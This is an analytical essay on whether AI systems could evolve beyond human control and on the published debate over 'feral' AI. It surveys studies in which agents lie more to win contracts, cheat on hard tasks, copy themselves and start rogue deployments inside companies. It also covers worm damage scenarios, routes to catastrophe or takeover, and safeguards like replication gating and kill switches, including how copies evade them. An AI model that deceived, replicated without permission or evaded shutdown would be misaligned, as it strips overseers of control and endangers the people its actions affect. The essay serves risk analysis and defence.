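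Müller and colleagues doubt that breeding AI will remain safe. Farmers selected cows for milk and sheep for wool, traits that did not affect human control of the animals. But people will select AI for intelligence, and humans control animals because humans are more intelligent. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues warn that selecting for intelligence means "closing the very gap that enables human control".

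Boudry's counterexample is chess computers, which programmers have selected for strength for decades. They now play far better than any human but have not become harder to control. He thinks a drive for dominance can only come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

Neither the comparison with chess programs nor the one with domesticated animals is very good. In their earlier paper, Boudry and Friederich describe a chess program's goal as short-sighted and narrow, and say that the program has no conception of what it is. An agent that runs a company's servers differs in these respects. On the other hand, people selected animals for more than superficial traits. They bred dogs to be docile, which made them easier to control, and nothing obvious prevents developers from selecting AI for both intelligence and obedience. But an AI, unlike a dog, might work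 out how it is being selected.

Müller and colleagues also expect AI to evolve much faster than animals. An AI agent that learns a better method can pass it on to every copy, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he built at work. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the Hungarian institute where Szathmáry works, evolvable AI could also improve by design instead of relying on useful mutations. Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming".

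AI systems could also borrow ready-made code. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks compares this to how bacteria acquire antibiotic resistance by taking genes from unrelated bacteria. An agent that lacked an ability it needed to survive could find a program that supplied it.

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is not very Darwinian because this sort of borrowing tangles the lines of descent. They are right about the classification, but bacteria also have tangled lines of descent, and hospitals still worry about resistant strains. The speed at which a harmful trait can spread matters more to the danger. However, speed doesn't determine the direction of change, and developers can distribute a safety fix just as quickly.

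### Many breeders, or none?

Müller and colleagues consider the selection of AI systems closer to ecology than to farming, and object that Boudry and Friederich picture a single breeder in control. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, so companies, hobbyists and criminals all select for different things. For example, a company may select a model for docility, and a social media platform may then select among its versions for how long they keep people scrolling.

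Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Medieval varieties of wheat and breeds of dog came from the separate and often unconscious choices of thousands of people, without a central authority planning them. He thinks such variety makes it less likely that AI systems will all evolve towards the same selfish type. He says criminals breed AI for their own purposes, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and that the harm is real but comes from human intentions.

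A criminal who selects AI agents for theft is indeed a breeder, but the danger doesn't depend on all systems evolving in the same direction. If 10,000 groups breed AI agents and one produces an agent that spreads without permission, the other 9,999 do not stop it. More breeders make the average system less predictable and an escape more likely.

Boudry's other main argument is that AI has no wild ancestry. Müller and colleagues had warned of a "Wuhan moment", a sudden outbreak with worldwide effects like the COVID-19 pandemic. Boudry points out that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had been evolving to infect animals for a very long time, while people have controlled AI's reproduction throughout its history. A reader of his essay adds that feral dogs do not turn back into wolves, and that although they may be more aggressive than pets, they still wag their tails and are more likely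 to lick people than bite them.

This is a reason to expect that an escaped AI system would at first behave much as its developers trained it to. It is less reassuring if someone has retrained the system to attack computers before it escapes. The system would also become dangerous sooner than dogs would if AI can evolve as fast as Steels fears.

### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry set out his view in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette in May 2026, and in "Domesticated, not feral", a July letter to PNAS. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), also published in PNAS, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry defend their claim that the danger is close.

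One argument is that breeders can only test how a complex AI system behaves, and tests miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will fail disastrously about ten times a day.

This is a strong argument for caution about AI in general, but it has little to do with evolution, because a model developed without selection could have the same flaw. Selection would make the flaw more common only if models with it did better in tests or in the market, and the reply doesn't show that they would.

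Müller and colleagues also suggest how a breeder scenario could turn into an ecosystem. A system that has learned to deceive people, whether through evolution or ordinary training, gains leverage over them. It could use that leverage to gain the ability to copy itself with inherited changes, after which people would no longer control its evolution. Boudry and Friederich had set such cases aside because they considered takeover by a deceptive AI to be a separate danger from natural selection. That is reasonable in a paper about natural selection, but it does not rule out deception as a route to uncontrolled evolution.

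The reply cites experiments at Fudan University and by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research as evidence that the danger is near. The Palisade agents were following the researchers' instructions, although the reply describes them as capable of "unauthorized self-copying". The experiments show that AI systems can do the copying that an ecosystem needs, but they do not show inherited differences between the copies or selection among them. Müller and colleagues agree that the systems' ability to copy themselves did not arise through evolution.

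They also concede the point about bats. They write that the coronavirus evolved in an ecosystem before it reached people, while evolvable AI may only be in its earliest stages. But they say Boudry misread the comparison, which was meant to show that experts knew before 2020 how new diseases reach people, and that stricter regulation could have restricted those routes.

Boudry finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody releases them. He also agrees that imperfect attempts to remove them would favour the ones best at evading removal, and he thinks governments should probably ban self-replicating agents in the wild. But he expects a long contest between feral AI and its opponents, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus companies, rather than the end of the world.

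### Family trees of AI models

Some of this dispute concerns models that already exist, and Hugging Face keeps records of the relationships among many of them. Developers who adapt an open-weight model can name the original as the parent when they upload their version. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these records in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* to draw family trees for 1.86 million models.

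Some lineages of AI models are nearly 40 generations deep. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants, including 18 direct children, only two of which had children of their own. Models in the same family resemble each other more than random pairs do, so there is heredity. There is also plenty of variation. In 15% of about 320,000 cases in which a developer adapted a parent model, the child had a different licence from its parent.

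Laufer and colleagues also found that siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. If mutation were random, each sibling would change in its own way, and siblings would differ more from each other than from the parent. The siblings must therefore be changing in the same direction. Licences tend to become less restrictive, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. Models tend to go from supporting many languages to listing only English. Documentation shrinks to about half the length of the parent's, and about 30% of derived models have documentation labelled as automatically generated.

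Laufer and colleagues attribute these trends to pressures from the market and developers' habits. They may be right, but the trends are not evidence of natural selection. Suppose 100 models with restrictive licences each have one child, and the developers of 15 of the children switch to a permissive licence. Permissive licences become more common even though every parent had the same number of children. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero, and this change belongs in the second term, which covers changes during copying. To detect selection, researchers would have to check whether models with permissive licences go on to have more descendants than similar models without them. They could do this with the public data.

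*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses the same data and describes another process that can look like selection. This is the founder effect, in which a trait becomes common because the few models that started a large family happened to have it.

Another limitation of the Hugging Face study is that its "genes" are mostly labels entered by developers or software, and a label such as the licence can change without altering the model's behaviour. *LLM DNA* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing how models behave. Its family tree, built from behaviour alone, without release dates, broadly matched the models' real history, including the succession from Llama 2 to Llama 3. So behaviour is inherited too, at least in the sense that related models act alike.

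The variation is not random. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) collected 935 results from experiments in which researchers altered part of an AI system's design. About 13% of the changes were beneficial, compared with an estimated 1–6% of mutations in living things. This supports Boudry and Friederich's claim that foresight guides AI development, though it suggests the foresight is modest. Published experiments are also a biased sample, because researchers mostly report changes they had some reason to try.

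*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out conditions under which whole models would undergo natural selection. It measures a model's fitness by its benchmark scores. Since people write the benchmarks and decide how much the scores matter, this is a breeder scenario. The Hugging Face records are consistent with that, because a person or company uploaded each model.

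### A market that bred bad arithmetic

An experiment from October 2026 comes closest to testing Hendrycks's claim about markets. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues had populations of 20 agents answer multiplication problems for money. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent that began with three wrong answers went bankrupt. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token they wrote. The software replaced each bankrupt agent with one whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a successful agent's prompt. The agents had no information about the payment rules and no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not plan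 ways to exploit those rules.

After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes. In the market that charged for tokens, the agents wrote about half as much and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Accuracy itself had no effect on an agent's income in that market. It fell because agents that write out their working get more answers right, but they also paid for more tokens. In the Price equation, accuracy therefore had a negative covariance with the number of copies.

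Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version with no money, in which the software removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but this could be chance because there were only ten runs. If the increase was real, rewriting prompts tends to make them better at arithmetic, and the charge for tokens was strong enough to reverse this. In eight of the ten runs with the token charge, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

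This supports Hendrycks's important point that a market can produce a trait that nobody chose or wants, without any agent intending it. It also shows that some cases don't fit neatly into either category, breeders or ecosystems. The researchers were breeders in that they controlled all the copying, but they let the market rule select the agents rather than choosing them one by one. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for something similar, when people changed a breed by keeping the animals they liked.

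The experiment is less alarming as a forecast, because it produced bad arithmetic rather than a drive for power, and real customers would soon notice that nine answers in ten were wrong and stop paying. Markets where customers cannot easily check the work, such as legal or medical advice, are more worrying.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios, then reflected on the results and revised their own strategies. Another model played the client and saw only what the bidders said about themselves. When the instructions allowed deception, Qwen3-Max lied more after revising its strategy, and the share of bids it won rose from 12% to 56%.

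But this is hardly evolution, because each agent revised its strategy only once and no agent left more descendants than another. The competition also didn't create the dishonesty. Before any revision, and with no mention of deception in their instructions, the six models told at least one lie in 84–94% of single bids. Ying and colleagues do show that lying benefits an agent when the client has no way to check, which is the condition Hendrycks's argument depends on.

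Selection can also favour cooperation. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could give resources to one another, and the most successful half of each generation advised the next. Over ten generations, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and those built on GPT-4o became less so. The rules were the same, so the outcome depended on the model as well as the competition. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that the models were simply rewriting strategies in a preferred direction, so Pilgrim and colleagues added the version without money.

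### Could people and AI evolve as one?

Hendrycks and his critics treat people and AI as separate parties, one of which might dominate the other. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has suggested that selection could act on both together. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, he argues that people and their AI devices could soon become parts of a new individual, as the ancestors of mitochondria did.

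This would require a person and a device to keep adapting to each other in ways that affect how many children the person has. The children would also have to inherit the arrangement. Rainey's solution is for people to copy the contents of their own devices to their children's devices when they have children.

An AI assistant might spend twenty years learning to manage a family's health and money. The parents could give their daughter a copy, and she could later give one to her son. If families with better assistants raise more children, those assistants become more common along with the families. This link between human and software reproduction was missing when Gillings and colleagues called heavy use of technology a symbiosis. Rainey adds that outside circumstances can impose such an arrangement, so a popular product feature might be enough, without people or devices first evolving a special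 ability.

*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), which Rainey wrote with Michael Hochberg, calls the possibility speculative. The biggest difficulty is timing, because a human generation takes 25 to 30 years and an AI company would replace its models many times in that period. Each replacement could erase whatever the family's assistant could have passed on. Assistants would also spread through advertising and sales, so one that was good at attracting new customers could overtake one that was good for families.

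If AI assistants did come to spread mainly by inheritance within families, this should make them less dangerous in one respect. Like a parasite that spreads only to its host's children, an assistant would do well only if the family did. But selection would favor assistants whose owners had more children, whether or not the families were happier, so an assistant that persuaded its owners to have more children than they wanted would spread very successfully.

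### Facts and caution

The dispute about how close an ecosystem scenario is can be turned into a set of measurements. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, propose examining each AI system for five properties:

- It can start new copies of itself.
- Changes to its prompts, memory, tools or code persist.
- Something produces such changes.
- Some variants have an advantage over others.
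- It can reach outside resources, such as web browsers or cloud computers.

They summarise the test as "Can this system become a lineage?"

The worm that Guan and colleagues tested had most of these properties. There is still no evidence on whether later copies inherited the code it rewrote and spread more successfully because of it. Researchers could look for this by comparing the code of successive copies. A positive result would mean that the ecosystem scenario had occurred on a small scale in a laboratory, and would count heavily against Boudry's view that AI is still thoroughly domesticated.

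Whether selecting for intelligence weakens control is also a factual question, which researchers could test with a version of Pilgrim and colleagues' market but can't settle with the examples of chess computers and cows. They could reward agents for completing difficult tasks, leave obedience unrewarded, and check in every generation whether the agents still stop when told to. They would need a comparison group without selection and a second market that also punished disobedience. If obedience declined only in the first market, breeders could fix the problem by selecting for both traits. A decline in both markets would give Müller and colleagues much better evidence than they have now.

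The rest of the disagreement is about caution. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further and argue that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible. Under that rule, it hardly matters whether Boudry is right about the timing, because a low probability of collapse would require the same response as a high one.

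They also find it alarming that their intuition agrees with that of Hendrycks, whom they call a top expert on AI safety. But they had read his paper and built on it, so their view is not independent of his and the agreement adds less than it seems to.

The Rio wording is easier to defend because it takes costs into account. Banning agents that spread by themselves would burden honest developers very little, and Boudry favours restrictions of this kind, as do Müller and colleagues. But the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports a much more demanding recommendation that human control over AI reproduction must be centralised, "absolute and complete". Taken literally, this would end the free copying and adaptation of models that produced Hugging Face's family trees. The case for such a restrictive measure depends heavily on how likely an ecosystem scenario is and how soon it could happen,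 which makes Boudry's objections important.

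## How could replicating software cause a global catastrophe?

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the April 2000 issue of Wired. His main concern, according to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), was destructive self-replication. He was thinking mostly of robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines, which could multiply in the physical world. But he considered replication inside computers a nuisance that would at worst disable a machine or bring down a network.

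That is still a fair description of what worms do to computers, but far more now depends on those computers. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that airlines stopped flights, hospitals cancelled operations and banks stopped processing transactions, at a cost of over $5 billion. The failure was accidental and involved no self-replicating software. Governments are now planning for something worse, and the G7 finance ministers have approved exercises to rehearse AI cyberattacks on banks, according to Sellers (2026) in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*.

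The argument's fifth premise is that replicating software could do harm on a global scale and be hard to stop. Such harm could mean a costly disruption, a catastrophe or human extinction. A costly disruption causes large financial losses, and perhaps some deaths, before people repair the damage. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people, but still allows an eventual recovery, unlike extinction. One of their examples is the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe. Writers have proposed several routes from spreading software to disaster, but most lead only to a costly disruption unless something else goes badly wrong.

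### A destructive worm

In "A Worst-Case Worm" (2004), Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, who had both helped analyse Slammer, estimated the damage a hostile government could do to the United States with a worm. According to Bekker's summary, *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (2004), they assumed that the attackers would have experienced programmers, months for testing, and flaws that nobody else knew about. The worm would spread through a file-sharing service found in every version of Windows since Windows 98, and get past firewalls by also using email and web servers. It would then wipe disks and overwrite the BIOS, the built-in program that starts a computer. Weaver and Paxson read the manuals for seven common BIOS systems and two motherboards, and found that software could overwrite all of them on their default settings.

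Weaver and Paxson assumed that the worm would infect 50 million computers. An earlier worm, Blaster, exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched almost a month before the worm's release, yet about eight million computers contacted Microsoft for a tool to remove it. A worm that used an unknown flaw would likely infect many more. Weaver and Paxson estimated the damage at $50 billion or more, based on $1,000 per computer, which was about 0.1% of world output that year. Slightly higher assumptions gave over $100 billion.

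These totals cover lost work, repairs, lost data and ruined equipment, but not knock-on effects or damage to critical infrastructure. Stuart Staniford, Weaver and Paxson's co-author on the 2002 warning about fast worms, withdrew his name from the paper because he thought the estimate was too low. He had a point, since a worm would be most likely to kill people by making infrastructure fail. But Weaver and Paxson left out these losses because they are hard to estimate and often grossly inflated.

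Fifteen years later, the insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies worked with CyRiM, a Singapore research project, on a similar exercise, *Bashe attack* (2019). In the scenario, a criminal gang hires six programmers, who avoid the mistakes that limited WannaCry, such as including the web address that was used to shut it down. When an employee opens an email attachment about a year-end bonus, the worm encrypts every computer on the company's network within minutes, demands $700 for each one, and emails itself to everyone in the victims' address books. It encrypts nearly 30 million devices in 24 hours.

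CyRiM costed three versions:

| Version | Devices with a vulnerable operating system | Companies infected, depending on size | Worldwide loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least severe | 43.1% | 1–9% | $85 billion |
| More severe | 97.3% | 2–16% | $159 billion |
| Most severe (also wipes backups) | 97.3% | 3–21% | $193 billion |

The losses are about 0.1–0.2% of world output in 2019. Most come from interrupted business rather than repairs, since cleaning 30 million devices at CyRiM's price of $350 each would cost only about $10 billion. The calculations cover only private companies, so a country with public hospitals would lose more than estimated.

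Even in the most severe version, where nearly every device in the world runs a vulnerable operating system, the worm infects at most about a fifth of companies, because companies differ in how they set up their security. Experts gave similar estimates in a survey of 93 cybersecurity experts that the reinsurer Munich Re and the analytics firm CyberCube published in 2025, described in ASIS International's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests*. According to Araullo (2025), in *Ransomware still dominates, but systemic events are harder to model*, the experts thought a major malware outbreak could affect a quarter of the world's systems but saw no plausible way for one to affect more than half.

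The experts gave these opinions before Guan and colleagues built a worm that devised a different attack for each machine. Differences between companies protect them well against a worm that carries one or two attacks, but less well against one that can look for new attacks, so I would be surprised if they gave the same upper limit today.

### Attacks on payments and power

The damage depends more on which machines are infected than on how many. Lloyd's (2023) modelled an attack on a major payments system and put the loss at $3.5 trillion over five years, about 18 times the loss in the worst version of the Bashe attack. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the larger one counts five years of lost output across the whole economy. Still, attacking a payments system that everybody uses would do far more damage than infecting 30 million office computers.

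The $3.5 trillion is an average of three cases, weighted by their probability. The mildest costs $2.2 trillion and the most extreme $16 trillion, or roughly 0.4% and 3% of world output over five years. Lloyd's gives the mildest case a probability of 3.3% and the most extreme 0.12%. It describes these as five-year probabilities, but also calls the mildest case a "1 in 30-year" event, which would mean 3.3% every year and about 15% over five years.

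Insurers disagree about whether they could pay for such events. Munich Re reports that modelled losses from extreme cyber events were more than twice the premiums insurers collect, and suggests that the market could absorb them. Swiss Re says that extreme cases exceed what private insurers can carry (Hinton, 2026). Insurers can survive a disaster partly because they cover so little of it, only 9–14% of the total loss in the Bashe attack.

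Even a $16 trillion loss would mean a long recession rather than a catastrophe in Grey and Segerie's sense. The weakest step in this route is the one from disabled computers to mass deaths, which would require hundreds of millions of people to go without electricity, clean water or food deliveries for weeks, in many countries at once. Technicians can reinstall a wiped computer, and in the meantime people can do some of the work on paper, as traders, police officers and nurses do in the Bashe attack scenario. When Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity in April 2025, engineers restored most of it within a day, though they did not have to rebuild their control systems first.

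Broken machinery would take much longer to replace. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, but it took years and millions of dollars to develop for that one target. Grey and Segerie expect AI to make such attacks cheaper by mapping industrial networks and finding their critical points. A worm that damaged equipment in many power grids at once could cause a catastrophe, but its developers would need to understand many kinds of equipment, and fast copying would not help them with that.

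### Software that crowds out everything else

A worm can make computers useless without destroying anything. In "AI weeds", a scenario the diplomat Joelle Jenny wrote for the World Economic Forum's 2018 *Global Risks Report*, programs slowly fill the internet until little else can run. Jenny explains how this could happen without malice.

Companies start with useful programs that tidy up computer systems. To let these programs work across many systems, for instance to manage data along a supply chain, the companies allow them to move between machines and copy themselves. They also let the programs rewrite their own code and hide from antivirus software that would interfere with them. Each ability has an innocent purpose, but together they allow the programs to copy themselves, vary and avoid removal. The programs then evolve to take up more and more memory and bandwidth.

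Hiding is the least convincing of these steps. A company that wants its antivirus software to ignore a program can put the program on a list of trusted software. A program that evolved to hide would also have trouble staying hidden while crowding out other software, because that takes a lot of memory, processing or bandwidth, and heavy use prompts owners and cloud companies to look for it. Programs that survive for years tend to be ones like Conficker, which did very little and so gave its victims no reason to remove it.

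Slammer crowded out other traffic until network operators blocked it. More sophisticated software could make itself harder to block. Jenny imagines it getting into health implants, air traffic control and nuclear plants, and forcing constant restarts. That could kill people, but she says it would not end the world. Her main concern is the gradual loss of a reliable internet, which would be a very damaging disruption.

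### Losing control slowly

Karl Ulrich of the University of Pennsylvania thinks the debate about AI risk focuses too much on artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with the full range of human abilities. In a 2026 article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, he argues that ordinary software already has what it needs to evolve in ways that weaken human control. He explores this through three stories about what he calls "digital proto-life".

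The first, "Lamarck", is about coding agents that modify themselves. Suppose a company gives such an agent a cloud computing budget and keeps whichever versions finish the most work. A version that requests more computing than it needs may finish more work, so the company could end up selecting for agents that are good at getting larger budgets. But whoever receives the bill can refuse to pay it. The scenario is weakest here, because this check fails only if the agents do so much of the company's work that nobody dares to stop them.

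"Remora", named after a fish that attaches itself to sharks, concerns companion chatbots that seek resources and benefit from their users' affection. A chatbot will keep more subscribers if its users feel guilty about cancelling. The chatbot personas that people spread on Reddit in 2025 suggest that some users will go to considerable trouble for a chatbot. But such attachments also seem to depend on the product, since new cases seem to have become rarer after OpenAI withdrew the model that produced most of them.

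In the third story, "Mycelium", trading bots operate through a DAO-LLC. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose rules run as software on a blockchain, and registering one as a limited liability company lets it sign contracts and own property. A bot inside such a company could earn money and pay for its own computers without an owner's permission. This is the most worrying of the three stories because most self-copying software lacks money. But a trading bot depends on exchanges, which can suspend trading or close its account.

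Ulrich expects such software to drain computing resources, trap users in harmful dependencies and infiltrate important parts of financial markets. These harms are real, but none comes close to affecting a tenth of humanity in the way the Black Death did. His stories describe what could happen without estimating how likely it is. They matter to the larger argument because they weaken the usual reply that people will switch off dangerous software. People may hesitate to switch off something that runs their company, comforts them or has a legal right to its bank account.

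### A population of AI copies

In November 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a threat model called "rogue replication", in which AI agents multiply outside anyone's control. According to Grey and Segerie, an AI system that replicates autonomously must make money, acquire computers, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt when circumstances or security measures change. Its copies then repeat these steps.

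Unlike an ordinary worm, self-replicating software that rents its computers needs money. Air and colleagues put the price of a machine able to run Qwen3.5-122B-A10B at $5–8 an hour, so a copy has to earn $120–192 a day to cover its own rent, and twice that to support a second copy. The population shrinks if copies earn less than their own rent, and can grow if they earn more, for as long as they find more work or more victims.

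Crime could pay for a fairly large population of agents. In the Bashe attack scenario, the gang collects $1.14–2.78 billion in ransoms. At $44,000–70,000 per machine per year, that would rent between 16,000 and 63,000 machines for a year. Each machine might run several agents at once, so this is a workforce the size of a large company's. A million machines would cost $44–70 billion a year. A criminal operation of that size would be hard to hide, and cloud companies could close its accounts. Agents could hijack other people's computers instead, but they would have to keep the owners from noticing that their most expensive machines were in use.

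AI systems have come much closer to completing some of these steps since METR published its model. In 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about two and a quarter hours, while METR's estimated threshold for autonomous replication was tasks that take weeks, according to Grey and Segerie. By late 2026, the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In tests, agents have also broken into machines that were easy targets and installed working copies. None of those tests required the copies to earn enough money to keep running or to survive for months while people tried to remove them.

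METR has shifted its attention towards what happens inside AI companies. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR set out to produce the first comprehensive, industry-wide assessment of the near-term risk of losing control of advanced AI. By May 2026, it had concluded that models at four companies could start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run on the company's own computers without permission. Robert Wiblin, discussing METR's findings, suggests that models might do this because companies train them to be very aggressive about convincing people that they have solved a problem. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

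A rogue deployment inside a company avoids several of the hardest steps because the company already has the weights and chips and pays for the electricity. The company can cut the power, but it may not know it needs to, especially if it relies on AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

Grey and Segerie argue that replication could lead to a "point of no return", because copies that evade detection and make money more efficiently would replace the others. This is a good reason to expect a rogue population to become harder to remove, but that would not necessarily put it in control. Conficker lasted for years without controlling anything. To cause a catastrophe, the population would also have to take some destructive action, such as attacking power grids or helping to make a weapon. Having many copies would make such an attempt more likely to succeed mainly because people could not stop it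 by shutting down one of them.

### Displacing people

In the most extreme route, AI replaces people as the dominant evolving system on Earth. Blackmore, Hendrycks, and Müller and colleagues all consider some version of this. It is the only route that inherently leads to extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

It also requires the most, because computers wear out, and replacing them takes mines, chip factories, power stations and ships, all of which need people. An AI population that killed its human workforce today would soon lose its electricity. This protection would disappear if machines could build and repair themselves, as Blackmore expects. But people would have to build that self-sustaining industry first, and it would be hard to overlook. They might do it willingly, because automated factories are profitable. In that case people would have handed over control through ordinary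 business decisions, and it would hardly matter whether any program could copy itself without permission.

A faster route to extinction needs a separate means of killing. *Here Are Some AI Doomsday Scenarios* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) mentions AI systems designing an unstoppable disease among the scenarios that researchers have warned about. In this scenario, the replicator that kills people is biological, which is close to what Joy feared in 2000. An AI system could design a disease without copying itself, but a population of copies could keep trying after people had stopped the first attempt.

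### Forty years without a collapse

Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably escape, but he doesn't expect a catastrophe, because computer viruses have been loose for decades without causing one. A new virus has an advantage at first because defenders have never seen it, but they update their protection long before it has infected every computer. Hackers then write another, and neither side wins for good. He expects the same with escaped AI systems, except that obedient ones will do much of the work of hunting them down.

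His second argument comes from biology. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and predators rarely kill all their prey. He acknowledges that our own ancestors were a large exception, since they wiped out many large animals. But those animals had no defenders as clever as the humans who hunted them, whereas escaped AI would have to compete with domesticated AI. Boudry concludes that escaped AI could threaten human existence only if one system improved itself so quickly that it won before anyone could respond, which he considers very implausible.

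In forty years, malware has not caused a global catastrophe. That is evidence against the risk, and it refutes any theory that self-copying software should already have ruined the world. But forty years is too short to rule out rare events. If a catastrophic worm appeared once every thirty years on average, there would still be about a 26% chance of seeing none in forty years. For an event expected once in 200 years, the chance would be 82%. Attackers' restraint may also explain part of the record. Grey and Segerie note that Chinese state hackers have reportedly gained positions inside critical American infrastructure, and argue that some devastating attacks have been avoided only because the attackers chose not to carry them out.

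Older worms also could not plan, or work out a new attack when one failed. Nor did they earn money to fund their own spread. Whatever Sality stole went to its operator. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested could already plan and adapt to some extent. These differences weaken the comparison with past malware, though defenders also have AI and far more computers to run it on.

In an arms race, defenders also have time to respond between attacks, but Slammer infected nearly all its targets before anyone could respond. It didn't cause a catastrophe because it carried no destructive payload. Boudry is probably right about which side would do better over many years, but a catastrophe could happen in a single day.

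The comparison with parasites is the weaker half of his case. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, but the hosts of a self-copying program are computers, so a program that harms people loses only whatever it needs people for. Parasites with a second host can be much more dangerous to the first. A fungal disease has wiped out dozens of frog species, partly because it survives in other amphibians that tolerate it. A host species can also survive a catastrophe, as humans survived the Black Death.

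For obedient AI to protect everyone, people also have to use it. Grey and Segerie point out that many organisations struggle with even basic security. WannaCry spread widely even though Microsoft had already released a patch.

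## What would keep replicating software in check?

The simplest safeguard against replicating software is to delete copies faster than the software makes them. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can achieve and how it can fail.

### Deleting copies

Suppose each copy of a program makes 0.5 new copies a day and survives for four days before somebody deletes it. Its reproduction number, R, is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the population grows. If defenders cut its survival to 1.5 days, R falls to 0.75 and the population shrinks. Starting from 1,000 copies, the next generation has 750, the one after that has about 560, and the total number of new copies is:

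1,000 × (0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + …) = 3,000

The program therefore dies out after making about 3,000 more copies.

Now suppose that one new copy in 1,000 inherits a change that doubles its survival to three days. About three of the 3,000 copies will have the change, and each of those has an R of 1.5. Even so, it may fail to make any copies before somebody deletes it. If the number of new copies per copy follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent events that happen at a steady average rate, the probability q that its line dies out satisfies:

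q = e^(−1.5(1 − q))

The solution is about 0.417, so each altered copy has a 58% chance of founding a lasting line. The number of altered copies also varies by chance and is zero about one time in 20. Allowing for this variation, the chance of at least one lasting line is 1 − e^(−3 × 0.583), or about 83%.

So defenders who had brought R well below 1 would probably still end up with a growing population. They would do much better if they responded slightly faster. If they cut survival from 1.5 days to one, the 1,000 copies would make only 1,000 more. About one of those would have the change, and its R would be exactly 1, so its line would eventually die out too. Starting earlier would also help. If defenders started when there were ten copies instead of 1,000, the chance of a lasting line would be under 2% even at 1.5 days' survival. But the original program takes only about twelve days to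 grow from ten copies to 1,000.

The one in 1,000 is the most doubtful number here. Computers copy files so accurately that helpful copying errors should be far rarer, and at one in a million the 83% falls to about 0.2%. However, a programmer can release an improved version at any time, and an agent that rewrites its own code could produce useful changes much more often than copying errors do.

Deleting copies also leaves their source in place. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, proves that unauthorised copies can accumulate even when each leaves fewer than one successor on average, if a growing authorised population keeps producing them.

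### Requiring permission to copy

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose "gating" replication, so that an AI system cannot copy itself freely. A person would have to approve each deployment and any attempt by a system to host itself, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. The proposal also includes licences, staged releases, audits and routine tests for deception.

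Researchers working on physically evolving machines had similar ideas earlier. In *Evolution of Things*, Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues (2011) worried about "runaway evolution", meaning uncontrolled population growth that might come with new, unwanted features. Keeping the machines in secure laboratories would reduce this risk, but it would rule out those that have to work among people, such as robot companions or tiny medical robots inside the body. For these, Eiben and colleagues wanted a kill switch. They also described a "freeze switch" that would stop further evolution without destroying existing machines.

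In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) proposed that robots should reproduce only in a central facility. Its staff could count the robots, limit daily production, test each robot before release and shut down reproduction. Designers could also try to make robots with no drive to reproduce elsewhere, but that drive might evolve anyway, so the staff would have to check every new robot for it. If robots did find another way to reproduce, which the researchers thought very unlikely, people could still control the supply of some essential ingredient.

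This plan suits robots, which need a factory, much better than software, which needs only a computer. For large AI models, the closest thing to an essential ingredient is the expensive chips they run on, but small worms don't need those chips.

Another weakness of a kill switch inside a program is that using it deletes only the copies that still have the switch, which leaves the machines to any copy that has lost it. An attacker can also leave the switch out from the start, as the programmers in the Bashe attack scenario do. It is safer to make the computer run only programs that have a valid permit, because a copy that loses its permit then stops working.

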